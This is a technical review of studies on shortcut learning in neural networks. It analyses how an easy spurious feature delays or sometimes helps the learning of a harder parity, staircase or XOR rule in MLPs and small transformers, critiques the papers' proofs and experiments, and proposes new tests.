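This offers a simpler explanation for the apparent threshold. The slowdown is small up to about r = 0.8 and then grows rapidly. In a plot, this would look much like a threshold even though there is no sudden jump.

The factor also explains why easier shortcuts cause longer delays. Suppose a network would need 100 epochs to learn the rule without a shortcut, and r = 0.9, which makes the factor 0.36. If the network learns the shortcut after 10 epochs, the remaining 90 epochs' worth of progress takes 90/0.36 = 250 epochs, for a total of 260. If it learns a harder shortcut after 60 epochs, the total is 171. A shortcut that takes 90 epochs to learn still raises the total to 118, which is consistent with Qiu and colleagues' finding that shortcuts almost as hard as the rule cause a delay.

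A higher learning rate could compensate for a smaller gradient, but random variation between examples also affects how many are needed to detect the signal. After the network has learned the shortcut, the signal and the variance of each example's contribution are both multiplied by roughly 4r(1 − r). The number of examples needed is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the signal, so it grows by a factor of about 1/(4r(1 − r)), which is 2.8 at r = 0.9 and 25 at r = 0.99. This may be why networks with limited data often fail to learn the rule at all.

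The derivation assumes that the network divides neatly into a part that has finished learning the shortcut and a part that has learned nothing. It gives the relative size of the gradient at that moment but, as Qiu and colleagues point out, not the actual size. The epoch counts above also assume that the factor stays the same until the network has learned the rule, but it changes as the rule begins to affect the output.

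### Separate groups of hidden units

The assumption of two separate parts comes from what Qiu and colleagues saw inside their networks. Late in training, some hidden units had large weights on the shortcut's bits, others had large weights on the rule's bits, and the rest had small weights everywhere. Almost all the shortcut units remained shortcut units throughout training. The units that eventually computed the rule had not developed large shortcut weights early on.

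To explain why shortcut units don't switch to the rule, Qiu and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which the rest of the network has learned the rule and a unit's shortcut weights are so large that they alone determine whether it is active. The unit's activity then carries no information about the rule's bits, and its average gradient on those bits is zero, so it has no tendency to start using them. This explains why an existing division between shortcut units and the rest of the network can last, but it doesn't show that the division has to form.

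The same pattern appeared in a four-layer network trained on a staircase task with a 10-bit shortcut and a 14-bit rule. In each hidden layer, the rule units received their input mainly from rule units in the layer below, and the shortcut units mainly from shortcut units.

Their evidence from images is weaker. For Waterbirds, they retrained the last layer of an image network twice, once to predict the bird and once to predict the background. The bird version relied on 135 units and the background version on 72, with 6 in common. But random selections of 135 and 72 units from the 1,622 that the original network used would also share about 6. The small overlap is therefore no evidence that the network had separated the two features.

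### Why the network keeps the shortcut

At r = 0.9, the shortcut remained decodable after the network had learned the parity rule, and the shortcut units kept large weights in both layers. Weight decay did not remove them, and when Qiu and colleagues made it too strong, the network could not learn the rule either. But at r ≈ 0.6, the shortcut units' weights shrank considerably once the network had learned the rule, and the shortcut became harder to decode.

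A short calculation shows why a network might keep a shortcut that it no longer needs. Suppose its output is γ꜀ times the rule plus γₛ times the shortcut. The average loss, without the constant factor of 2, is

L = −r log φ(γ꜀ + γₛ) − (1 − r) log φ(γ꜀ − γₛ)

The shortcut makes the network more confident on agreeing examples and less confident on conflicting ones. Since there are more agreeing examples, relying moderately on the shortcut lowers the average loss. As long as γ꜀ is larger than γₛ, every answer is still correct.

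When γ꜀ is zero, the best value of γₛ is log(r / (1 − r)), as before. Qiu and colleagues write that it tends to zero as γ꜀ grows without limit. However, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives a limit of half the original value:

| r | Best γₛ before the network learns the rule | Best γₛ when it is very confident in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

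This makes the case for retention stronger than they claim. Minimising this loss favours keeping half of the shortcut's effect, however well the network has learned the rule. Once γ꜀ is large, the loss is also close to zero on all examples, so the gradient barely changes the shortcut's weights.

The calculation explains why the shortcut has less weight at r = 0.6 than at r = 0.9. It does not fully explain why the shortcut fades at r = 0.6, because the best value falls by half at every agreement rate. Both features persist, which also matters for remedies that keep the hidden layers and retrain only the last one.

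### When the network learns both at once

On the parity task, there is a clear period when the network follows only the shortcut, but there is no such period on staircase tasks. With a 7-bit shortcut, a 14-bit rule and r = 0.9, Qiu and colleagues' network learned both staircase functions at the same time, starting with their simplest terms. An easier shortcut or a higher agreement rate again delayed learning of the rule, and the results varied less between runs than for parity.

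The network learns the rule and the shortcut in overlapping periods because their first steps have similar correlations with the label. Qiu and colleagues prove that adding a shortcut leaves the correlation of each term in the rule unchanged, while the correlation of each term in the shortcut is multiplied by 2r − 1. If the rule is a thresholded 14-bit staircase, its first bit has a correlation of 0.21 with the label. If the shortcut is a 7-bit staircase, the correlation of its first bit is 0.31, which falls to 0.25 when r is 0.9. The network can therefore detect the first step of the rule almost as easily as the first step of the shortcut. In the parity task, neither function has a first step of this kind.

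Remedies that identify conflicting examples from a network's early mistakes have a problem in the staircase task, because the mistakes and the conflicting examples are never the same set.

### A proof for XOR with a one-bit shortcut

Qiu and colleagues' calculations cover separate moments in training. LaBonte and Muthukumar follow all of training in a smaller task, where the rule is the XOR of bits 1 and 2 and the shortcut is bit 3. Their network has one hidden layer, and SGD trains both layers together on fresh batches.

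For comparison, they use a result without a shortcut. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that such a network can learn the XOR of two bits in a string of length d from about d examples, multiplied by some power of log d. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem says that with a strong enough shortcut, the same kind of network still relies on the shortcut after a similar amount of training. With probability at least 1 − d^(−C), where C is a large constant, it reaches

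accuracy on agreeing examples ≥ 1 − d^(−C)

accuracy on conflicting examples ≤ d^(−C)

When 1 − r shrinks faster than 1/log d, conflicting examples become a small share of the data, but each batch can still contain many of them. For example, if their share is 1/(log d)² and d is one million, about 0.5% of examples conflict. The theorem requires batches of far more than d examples, so each batch would contain well over 5,000 conflicting ones.

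The starting weights also have to be small, with a size θ that shrinks as d grows. The number of hidden units has to grow faster than (log d)⁵, and the batch size faster than d(log d)⁶/θ². These conditions are for very long strings and omit constants, but they seem much stricter than necessary. For d = 100 and θ = 0.01, the expressions come to about 2,000 hidden units and almost ten billion examples per batch. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the predicted phases in a simulation with 10 hidden units and batches of 5,000 examples.

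How closely the training budget matches Glasgow's depends on θ. If θ shrinks like one over a power of log d, the batches have the usual size of d times a power of log d, and the theorem covers fewer steps than Glasgow's result by a factor of log log d. If θ shrinks like one over a power of d, the number of steps matches, but the batches have to be much larger. The network then trains on more data than Glasgow's needs and still does not learn the XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar add that such small starting weights probably also slow the learning of the XOR, so the shortcut may not account for the whole difference.

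#### Three phases of training

The proof divides each hidden unit's weights into a part for the shortcut bit, a part that helps to compute the XOR, a part that works against the XOR, and a part for the irrelevant bits. It then tracks the size of each part through three phases. With learning rate η, and leaving out constants, they last:

| Phase | Number of steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log d / d) / η | The shortcut weights take the right sign |
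| Ib | log log d / η | The shortcut weights outgrow all others |
| II | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η | The shortcut suppresses the XOR |

A hidden unit can support the shortcut if its weight on bit 3 has the same sign as its output weight. In about half the units, the two weights start with opposite signs. In phase Ia, the gradient pushes the weight on bit 3 towards the sign of the output weight, at a rate proportional to r − ½. Because the starting weights are small, the signs soon match in these units too.

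In phase Ib, the shortcut part and the XOR part both grow roughly exponentially, but the shortcut part has a head start. At each step, their sizes change by approximately

shortcut: η(|w₃| + θ)

XOR: at most η(‖w_XOR‖ + θ(log d)^C / √d)

The second term for the XOR is smaller by a factor of about √d, ignoring powers of log d. The XOR part gets a useful gradient only from inputs on which the two XOR bits decide whether the unit is active. When the irrelevant bits contribute most of the unit's input, this happens on only about one string in √d. The shortcut bit correlates with the label directly, so its gradient does not depend on these inputs. By the end of the phase, the network outputs bit 3 on almost every string, although the XOR part is still growing.

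The suppression starts in phase II. Let γ be the size of the network's output when it follows the shortcut. The shortcut weight now changes by approximately

η w₃ (r − φ(γ))

The shortcut weight would stop growing at φ(γ) = r, or γ = log(r / (1 − r)), the same value Qiu and colleagues derived for a network that uses only the shortcut. In the theorem, r approaches 1, so this limit rises and the shortcut weight keeps growing until γ reaches about log log d. Meanwhile, the gradient for the XOR part shrinks exponentially as γ grows. The same process produces the factor 4r(1 − r), which falls to zero as r approaches 1.

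Only phase II requires conflicting examples to become vanishingly rare. Phases Ia and Ib proceed the same way at a fixed agreement rate such as 0.9, so the network still learns the shortcut first.

### What happens at a fixed agreement rate

The theorem describes the network at the end of phase II but does not cover later training. At a fixed r, the shortcut weight reaches its limit, and the XOR part still gets some gradient. LaBonte and Muthukumar therefore expect the network to learn the XOR eventually.

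Their simulations support this. They used strings of 100 bits, 10 hidden units, a learning rate of 0.05 and starting weights of size 0.01. In the r = 0.9 run that illustrates the three phases, the XOR part stayed small while the shortcut weights grew. With weaker shortcuts, several units began to learn the XOR around step 500, and the shortcut weights first rose and then fell. In simulations with 50 units, networks trained with weaker shortcuts eventually classified both agreeing and conflicting examples perfectly.

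The units in the trained networks again divided into separate groups. Those with a large XOR part had small shortcut weights, and vice versa. More units learned the XOR when conflicting examples were more common. The shortcut did not disappear completely, even when it was fairly weak.

To estimate when the XOR overtakes the shortcut, LaBonte and Muthukumar use an idealised model with a single unit. It assumes that the output weight is always the same size as the shortcut weight, and that the shortcut weight has already reached its limit, √γ*, where γ* = log(r / (1 − r)). While the XOR part is small, it grows exponentially at the rate

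R = 2r(1 − r)γ*

If it starts at size w₀, it catches up with the shortcut weight after a time of

τ* = log(√γ* / w₀) / R

and dividing τ* by the learning rate gives the number of steps. The factor 2r(1 − r) is the average probability of the wrong label, the same quantity as in Qiu and colleagues' derivation. With w₀ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.05, the formula gives:

| r | Growth rate R | Steps until the XOR catches up |
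|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.19 | 660 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 320 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 370 |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 1,700 |
| 0.999 | 0.014 | 11,400 |

These counts exclude the time the shortcut weight takes to reach its limit. At high r, they agree with Qiu and colleagues' finding that the network takes much longer to learn the rule as r increases.

At lower r, the model is misleading. It predicts that the XOR part grows fastest at about r = 0.82 and barely grows near r = 0.5, although Glasgow proved that networks learn the XOR when there is no shortcut. This happens because the model assumes that only the shortcut can make the output weight large, so the XOR part depends on the shortcut to grow. Chou and Hoang found that transformers learned the rule more often at higher r, but this model is too unrealistic at low r to explain their result. The model also places both features in the same unit, whereas the simulated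 networks kept them mostly apart.

The model helps explain why the shortcut weights fall. LaBonte and Muthukumar first suggest that these weights overshoot their limit and then shrink, which gives the network a chance to learn the XOR. In the idealised model, however, the shortcut weight approaches its limit without overshooting. The XOR part grows anyway, and its growth then pushes the shortcut weight down. If real networks behave the same way, the shortcut's decline results from learning the rule rather than enabling it.

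### Which findings are proved?

LaBonte and Muthukumar write that their work formally proves or supports the four main findings of Qiu and colleagues. The support varies considerably. Their first finding, that easier shortcuts slow down the learning of the rule, takes up the first two rows of this table:

| Finding | What is proved | What is only observed |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut delays the rule | For a one-bit shortcut and an XOR rule, as r approaches 1; the factor 4r(1 − r), if the network has separate parts | The delay for longer parities and for staircase functions |
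| Easier shortcuts cause longer delays | An easier parity has a larger initial gradient | The effect on total learning time |
| The network can learn both at the same time | Both parts grow during phase Ib of the XOR task | Simultaneous learning in staircase tasks |
| Separate units learn the shortcut and the rule | Nothing about how the groups form | Separate groups in parity, staircase and XOR tasks |
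| The network keeps the shortcut | The best γₛ stays above zero, if the network has already learned both features | Retention in parity, staircase and XOR tasks |

LaBonte and Muthukumar count it as proved that easier shortcuts cause longer delays, but their theorem covers only one shortcut and one rule. It shows that a one-bit shortcut can keep a network from learning XOR within a certain budget. Proving the broader claim would require comparing at least two shortcuts of different difficulty. Their paper lists work on several features of different complexity as a future direction.

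*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) cites both papers as establishing that simple shortcuts compete with harder rules. This is a fair reading for small networks, since the experiments and the theory support the same conclusion. The proof applies only to networks with one hidden layer, trained on fresh batches of random bits. LaBonte and Muthukumar say that extending it to three or more layers would be difficult, and that training that reuses examples would require different techniques.

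## When does a stronger shortcut help the hard rule?

A stronger shortcut can make a network more likely to learn the rule, even though it delayed learning of the rule in the experiments described so far. Chou and Hoang found this in two-layer transformers trained on sums of integers, and their counts leave little doubt about the effect in these networks. The shortcut in their task is part of the rule, so a network that learns the shortcut has already learned something it needs for the rule. Their measurements fit this explanation better than the one they give, which is that conflicting examples come to dominate training.

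### How often the transformers learned the rule

Chou and Hoang used transformers with one or two layers and one or two attention heads per layer (heads are attention computations that run in parallel). The models represent each token with 64 numbers, and the MLP in each layer has 128 hidden units. Chou and Hoang trained them with a weight decay of 0.1, using AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. With batches of 4,096, one pass over the 16,384 training examples (an epoch) takes four steps, so 15,000 epochs take 60,000 steps.

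The table gives the number of runs, out of 30, that got every conflicting test example right at some point:

| Network | Largest number as shortcut: r = 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.9 | First number as shortcut: r = 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 10 / 2 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 2 |
| One layer, two heads | 3 / 3 / 1 | 1 / 10 / 1 |
| Two layers, one head | 3 / 8 / 16 | 0 / 16 / 20 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 / 13 / 23 | 0 / 20 / 23 |

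Two-layer networks succeeded more often as r rose, with either shortcut, but one-layer networks did not. With the largest number as the shortcut, the one-head version of the one-layer network went from ten successes to none as r rose. With the first number as the shortcut, both one-layer versions did best at r = 0.7.

The one-layer results are less reliable than they look. At r = 0.5 the sampling favours neither group, so networks in both tasks train on practically the same data: random sequences labelled with the parity of their sum. One-layer, one-head networks should succeed equally often in both tasks, but they succeeded ten times in one and once in the other. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. One possible cause is that runs of the same task shared a training set and its quirks. The two-layer, two-head networks show no such gap at r = 0.5, where none of their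 60 runs succeeded.

In the versions with remainders after division by 3 (mod 3), where the chance rate is one third, the successes out of 30 were:

| Network | First number as shortcut: r = 0.15 / 0.33 / 0.5 | Largest number as shortcut: r = 0.15 / 0.33 / 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 7 / 11 / 11 | 8 / 2 / 15 |
| One layer, two heads | 9 / 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 2 |
| Two layers, one head | 25 / 0 / 24 | 3 / 0 / 0 |
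| Two layers, two heads | 28 / 0 / 27 | 8 / 1 / 5 |

With the first number as the shortcut, two-layer, two-head networks learned the rule in 93% of runs at r = 0.15, 0% at r = 0.33 and 90% at r = 0.5. A shortcut that is wrong unusually often therefore helps about as much as one that is right unusually often. Chou and Hoang conclude that the effect depends on how far r is from the chance rate, in either direction. A second layer does not help with every shortcut. With the largest number as the shortcut, the best network had one layer and one head, and Chou and Hoang have no explanation for this.

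When the weight decay was raised to 0.4, the main pattern held but successes were less likely to last. Two-layer, two-head networks with the largest number as the shortcut succeeded in 1 run at r = 0.5, 17 at r = 0.7 and 21 at r = 0.9. Only six of the 21 successes at r = 0.9 were stable, so the lasting advantage over r = 0.5 is much smaller. Some networks also fell back towards the shortcut at the lower weight decay.

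### Do conflicting examples take over?

Chou and Hoang call their proposed mechanism *shortcut saturation*. The network first learns the shortcut and fits the agreeing examples, whose loss and gradients then shrink towards zero. It still gets the conflicting examples wrong, so they keep producing large gradients, which push it towards the rule. A second layer lets the network build the rule while the first still computes the shortcut. At r = 0.5 there is no useful shortcut to learn, so this process never starts.

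*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes a parallel effect of model size in networks trained on a mixture of common and rare regression tasks. Once a network had enough units to fit the common tasks, the gradients from those tasks weakened and stopped erasing what it had learned from the rare ones. A small network lost that progress between one batch of rare examples and the next. Language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

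This supports the idea that capacity matters at r = 0.9, but it doesn't explain the failures at r = 0.5. In Huang and colleagues' account, rarity hurts learning, so making conflicting examples more common should help. Their tasks also use separate features and don't contradict one another, while a shortcut gives the wrong answer on every conflicting example.

To test the mechanism, Chou and Hoang computed the gradient separately on agreeing and conflicting test examples. They compared the two gradients' sizes and directions, using cosine similarity for direction (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions). With the largest number as the shortcut, the averages at the end of training were:

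| Network | r | Conflicting gradient divided by agreeing gradient | r / (1 − r) | Cosine similarity | Successes out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 | −0.46 | 10 |
| One layer, one head | 0.7 | 2.37 | 2.33 | −0.95 | 2 |
| One layer, one head | 0.9 | 8.84 | 9 | −0.98 | 0 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0.7 | 2.57 | 2.33 | −0.50 | 13 |
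| Two layers, two heads | 0.9 | 16.8 | 9 | −0.08 | 23 |

The conflicting gradient is much larger at r = 0.9, but these are averages over two equal-sized test sets. In the training data, agreeing examples are nine times as common, so a conflicting gradient nine times as large only makes the two groups' total contributions equal.

In fact, a ratio of r/(1 − r) is what one would expect from a network that has stopped improving. Let gₐ be the average gradient on agreeing examples and g꜀ the average on conflicting ones. The training gradient is

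r gₐ + (1 − r) g꜀

If this is zero, then g꜀ = −gₐ · r/(1 − r), so the two gradients point in opposite directions and, at r = 0.9, g꜀ is 9 times as large as gₐ. One-layer networks at r = 0.9 come very close to this, with a size ratio of 8.84 and a cosine similarity of −0.98, and none of them learned the rule.

The ratio of 16.8 in two-layer networks is well above 9, but it varies widely between runs (the standard deviation is 12.7). It was also measured at the end of training, after most of the networks had learned the rule, so it could be a result of learning the rule rather than a cause.

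Saturation has another problem as an explanation. In Qiu and colleagues' derivation, the total gradient towards the rule at r = 0.9 is only 0.36 times as large as it is without a shortcut. AdamW could compensate for much of this, because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. But that would only remove a disadvantage of r = 0.9, and wouldn't give it an advantage over r = 0.5.

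### What changed inside the networks

Chou and Hoang also examined the attention heads. To use the largest number as a shortcut, a head can give larger numbers more attention and pass on the parity of the number it selects. They measured the preference for larger numbers as the rank correlation between a number's size and its attention score. In two-layer, two-head networks at r = 0.9, this correlation peaked at 0.98 and ended at 0.68. In one-layer, one-head networks it stayed at 0.97. At r = 0.5, the average correlation in the two-layer networks never exceeded 0.30, so they never had a strong shortcut.

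Networks that learned the rule also put less attention on the largest number. Among two-layer, two-head networks at r = 0.9, this attention averaged 22% in the 23 that learned the rule and 62% in the seven that did not. These figures come from a single test sequence, the same one for every network.

In another test, they looked for heads that help with both groups of examples. To count, a head had to lower accuracy on both groups when switched off, and copying its activity from one group to the other had to carry over its effect. All 30 two-layer, two-head networks developed such a head at r = 0.9, after 960 epochs on average. But so did 23 of the 30 networks at r = 0.5, and none of those learned the rule, so having such a head is not enough to learn it.

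The evidence is correlational, as Chou and Hoang acknowledge. They did not weaken the agreeing gradients or force attention away from the largest number to see if this changed whether the model learned the rule.

### Why does the shortcut delay the rule in other experiments?

The studies that found the opposite effect differ from this one in several ways at once:

| | Qiu and colleagues | LaBonte and Muthukumar | Chou and Hoang |
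|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a stronger shortcut | Delays the rule | Suppresses or delays the rule | Makes success more likely with two layers |
| Network | MLP | MLP | Transformer |
| Optimiser | SGD | SGD | AdamW |
| Training data | Mostly fresh | Fresh | 16,384 fixed examples |
| Measure | Time to learn the rule | Accuracy and weight growth | Share of successful runs |
| Position of the shortcut | Separate from the rule | Separate from the rule | Part of the rule |
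| Result without a useful shortcut | Learns the rule | Learns the rule | Rarely learns the rule with two layers |

Differences in what is measured could explain some of the disagreement. If networks always learn the rule at r = 0.5, a shortcut cannot raise the success rate, but it can delay learning. If they almost never learn it, few or no runs have a time to success that a shortcut could lengthen. A shortcut could also slow the fastest runs while increasing the number that learn the rule.

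Fixed data is not a sufficient explanation, because strong shortcuts also reduced final performance in Qiu and colleagues' runs on fixed training sets. Combining fixed data with a transformer does not seem to be enough either. Paren's transformer reliably learned a lone 16-bit feature from 8,000 examples. When the data also contained five weak shortcuts of 4 or 6 bits, each right 60% of the time, the transformer had trouble learning features of 10 bits or more, despite ten times as many training steps. The shortcuts did not help, though they may not be the only cause of the difficulty, because the extra bits also make the relevant ones harder to find.

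That leaves the shortcut's position as a strong candidate explanation. Paren's shortcuts were separate from the rule, as in the MLP studies, while Chou and Hoang's shortcut was one of the five numbers in the sum.

### A first step towards the rule

A shortcut that is part of the rule could help because a network that learns it has learned something the rule also requires. This explanation is an inference from the task's structure and the published measurements, and Chou and Hoang do not propose it.

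Write sᵢ = +1 if the i-th number is even and −1 if it is odd. The label is then

y = s₁s₂s₃s₄s₅

Each of the 20 integers is a separate token, and nothing in the input marks it as odd or even. At r = 0.5, no single number correlates with the label, so the network can learn which tokens are odd and which are even only by considering all five numbers together. If the first number is a shortcut with r = 0.9, its parity has a correlation of 0.8 with the label. The average label is then +0.8 for every even first number and −0.8 for every odd one, which gives a clear gradient for sorting the 20 tokens into two groups.

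Learning to sort tokens into odd and even at the first position also helps at the other four, because a transformer normally represents a given integer by the same list of numbers (its embedding) wherever it appears. Once the tokens are sorted, the 3.2 million possible sequences reduce to 32 patterns of odd and even. At r = 0.9, the training set contains about 920 examples of each agreeing pattern and 100 of each conflicting one, which should be enough to learn the rule easily.

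Chou and Hoang's measurements of token parity fit this account. They measured how well a head's output separates odd from even integers, on a scale with a maximum of 0.867. In two-layer, two-head networks, the average was 0.80 at r = 0.9 when the shortcut was strongest, before the rule had fully developed. At r = 0.5, the average was 0.29.

The mod-3 results are stronger evidence because they are hard to explain by saturation. At r = 0.15, the shortcut rules out one label most of the time but doesn't distinguish between the other two. A network that uses only the shortcut can give each of those two a probability of 42.5%, so no group of examples comes close to zero loss. At r = 0.5, the best it can do is 50%. Yet with the first number as the shortcut, two-layer networks succeeded more often at these settings than in either parity task with integers from 0 to 19.

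By contrast, a first step only requires the shortcut to carry some information about the label. For three labels, the counterpart of the correlation 2r − 1 is (3r − 1)/2, which is 1 if the shortcut is always right and 0 at the chance rate. It equals −0.275 at r = 0.15, about zero at r = 0.33 and 0.25 at r = 0.5. The shortcut is almost equally strong at r = 0.15 and r = 0.5, where the success rates were 93% and 90%.

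This explanation has gaps. One-layer, one-head networks at r = 0.9 also separated odd from even tokens fairly well (0.74) but never learned the rule when the largest number was the shortcut. They probably lacked the capacity to combine five parities while still using the shortcut. The task is also far from a true staircase function. With the first number as the shortcut, the only other product of parities that correlates with the label contains all five numbers, so the network has to add the other four at once. The explanation also does not account for why two-layer networks did so poorly on the mod-3 task with the largest number as the shortcut.

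### Did the networks memorise the data at r = 0.5?

Two-layer networks may have failed at r = 0.5 because they memorised the training examples. Chou and Hoang do not report training accuracy for these runs, so this is uncertain, but several indirect signs suggest it.

A two-layer network of this size has about 66,000 weights, not counting the embeddings, or about four per training example. It could easily have memorised the 16,384 training labels over 15,000 epochs. At the end of training, the gradients from agreeing and conflicting test examples were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.12. In a network that has learned nothing, they should be nearly opposite, because the labels match the shortcut in one group and contradict it in the other. These networks had therefore learned something other than the shortcut or the rule.

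The loss was also unusually sensitive to small changes in the weights. This *sharpness* averaged 95 for two-layer, two-head networks at r = 0.5 and 39 at r = 0.9. Memorised solutions are often sharp, but sharpness is weak evidence of memorisation, since Chou and Hoang found no consistent relationship between sharpness and success.

If the networks did memorise the data, they failed at r = 0.5 because learning the rule could no longer lower the training loss, not because two groups of gradients were in balance. A shortcut might then help by getting the network to learn the parity of individual numbers before it memorises the data. This explanation would also fit the results on the easier version with integers from 0 to 10, where the training set covers a far larger share of the possible sequences and all ten two-layer, two-head runs succeeded at r = 0.5.

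Repeated data can also speed up learning, which suggests a third explanation. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained MLPs on the parity of 6 bits out of 20. The networks needed 1,500 steps when every step used the same 16,384 strings, and more than 2,000 when every step used all 1,048,576 possible strings. The researchers argue that accidental correlations in a small sample make the later layers grow faster, which speeds up learning in the first layer. Training on a small set with random labels produced a similar speed-up, so the correlations need not be related to the rule.

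A shortcut could have the same effect, only stronger. Accidental correlations in 16,384 examples are about 1/√16,384, or 0.008, while a shortcut at r = 0.9 has a correlation of 0.8. The effect also appears in LaBonte and Muthukumar's idealised model, where the rule grows faster when the shortcut has enlarged the output weight. But then separate shortcuts should help too, and they did not in Qiu and colleagues' networks. Those networks used different hidden units for the shortcut and the rule, so larger output weights on the shortcut units may not have helped the rule units.

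### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most informative experiment would take the shortcut out of the sum. One could add a sixth token that matches the label 90% of the time, drawn from symbols that appear nowhere else, and leave everything else unchanged. Two further experiments would keep r at 0.5 and supply one of the proposed benefits directly. For two-layer networks, the explanations predict:

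| Experiment | Saturation | First step | Faster growth of later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shortcut with its own symbols, r = 0.9 | Helps | Does not help | Helps |
| Embeddings that already separate odd from even, r = 0.5 | Does not help | Helps | Does not help |
| Higher learning rate for the later layers, r = 0.5 | Does not help | Does not help | Helps |

A variant of the first experiment would draw the sixth token from the same 20 integers and use its parity as the shortcut, again without including it in the sum. If this helped but separate symbols did not, the benefit would come from learning which integers are odd, and the shortcut would not have to be part of the rule. Repeating each experiment on fresh data, where memorisation helps little, would show whether the failures at r = 0.5 depend on the small training set.

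## How do architecture, data and noise change the outcome?

More data does not always help a network learn a parity. In Paren's experiments, MLPs learned longer parities as the training set grew, but transformers with a fixed number of training steps did best with 8,000 examples and failed with an unlimited supply. Noise partly reverses the MLPs' advantage, since transformers handle noisy parities better than MLPs or LSTMs do. But on many other rules, noise leads transformers to learn a simpler function than the one that produced the labels.

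### Larger training sets

Paren first trained both networks on a single parity, without noise or shortcuts. A 16-bit feature in these experiments has 16 bits in total, half of them relevant. Training lasted 10,000 steps of 256 examples each, or until training accuracy reached 99.99%. The MLP reliably learned features of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformer did as well as the MLP with 8,000 examples, but more data made it worse. Its accuracy on new examples was:

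| Training examples | Times each example came up | 10 bits | 12 bits | 14 bits | 16 bits | 18 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1,067 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.2% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 320 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75.7% |
| 24,000 | 107 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 54.9% |
| 80,000 | 32 | 100% | 97.5% | 90.0% | 73.6% | 50.1% |
| Fresh at every step | – | 78.5% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

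The 18-bit column shows both failures described earlier. The network memorised the training set of 2,400 examples (overfitting), but with 80,000 it was still at chance in training (undertraining). With 8,000 examples, it reached 88.9% in training and 75.7% on new examples, the best result at this length.

To separate the amount of data from the amount of training, Paren then increased the number of steps in proportion to the training set, so that the transformer saw each example about 320 times. The longest feature it learned reliably rose from 14 bits with 2,400 examples to 16 with 8,000, 18 with 80,000 and 20 with 240,000, which took up to 300,000 steps. More data therefore hurt performance only when training did not increase in proportion. In one comparison, a transformer twice as wide, with twice as many steps and 30 times as much data, did worse than the standard one.

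Paren argues that larger training sets make the transformer learn more slowly, even when the number of steps grows with them. The evidence is that, on 22-bit features, training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples but 77.1% with 240,000 examples and ten times as many steps. However, a small training set is easier to memorise, and accuracy on new examples was higher with the larger set (70.2%) than with the smaller one (59.7%). These runs therefore do not show that the network learned the parity more slowly from more data. The runs with 10,000 steps are better evidence, because they compare different training sets after the same amount of training.

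### What slows the transformer down?

Paren attributes the slowdown to the diversity of the data and treats the runs on fresh data as free of repetition, but short features do repeat in those runs. There are only 4,096 strings of 12 bits, so 10,000 fresh batches of 256 contain each string about 625 times. A fixed training set of 80,000 examples contains each about 20 times. Both networks saw every possible string many times, yet one reached 97.5% and the other stayed at chance.

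The fixed set and the fresh batches differ in how evenly the strings occur. In the fixed set, the number of copies of each string varies by chance, typically between about 15 and 24, and the same strings remain over-represented for the whole run. With fresh batches, these differences average out. This fits Liu and colleagues' explanation that accidental correlations in a fixed sample speed up learning by making the later layers grow faster.

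Liu and colleagues found the effect in both MLPs and two-layer transformers trained with small batches, and in MLPs trained on the whole data set at every step. It persisted when they balanced the training set so that each input bit averaged zero. It became much smaller when they adjusted the starting weights or learning rates of individual layers. The MLPs in Paren's study showed no such effect, perhaps because their settings already suited the task, but no experiment has tested this explanation.

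Paren also suggests that attention may find the relevant bits quickly only if the gradient signal is strong compared with its random variation, a condition that could become harder to meet as the data become more diverse. Measuring the gradients during training would test this, but Paren leaves that to later work.

The small number of strings also affects what the test scores mean. A random training set of 24,000 examples contains over 99% of all 12-bit strings, so a network could pass the test by memorising a table of answers. At 16 bits, 8,000 examples cover only about an eighth of the strings, so perfect accuracy on new examples requires the network to have learned the parity.

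### Five weak features against a perfect one

When shortcuts are present, a network may settle for them instead. Paren tested this with the data that combine five weak features and one perfect parity. A majority vote of the weak features, each right 60% of the time, is right when at least three of the five are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

A network that scores well above 68.3% on new examples must therefore be using the perfect feature.

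With 8,000 examples and 100,000 steps, both architectures reached about 99.9% accuracy in training, but they used the perfect feature reliably only when it was short. The limit depended on the length of the weak features. To learn the parity, a network has to find its relevant bits among all the bits in the input, and the number of possible subsets grows with the weak features too. Counting these subsets gives:

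| Length of each weak feature | Longest perfect feature learned | Possible subsets | Next length, not learned reliably | Possible subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 12 bits | 74,613 | 14 bits | 346,104 |
| 4 bits | 8 bits | 20,475 | 10 bits | 142,506 |
| 6 bits | 8 bits | 73,815 | 10 bits | 658,008 |

The networks succeeded in the cases with fewer than 75,000 subsets and had trouble in those with more than 142,000. The size of the search alone could explain this pattern, without competition from the weak features. Competition should also be mild here. For a shortcut that is right 68.3% of the time, Qiu and colleagues' factor 4r(1 − r) is 0.87, so learning the shortcut would slow learning of the rule by only about 15%. A control in which the same extra bits are random would settle whether competition contributes.

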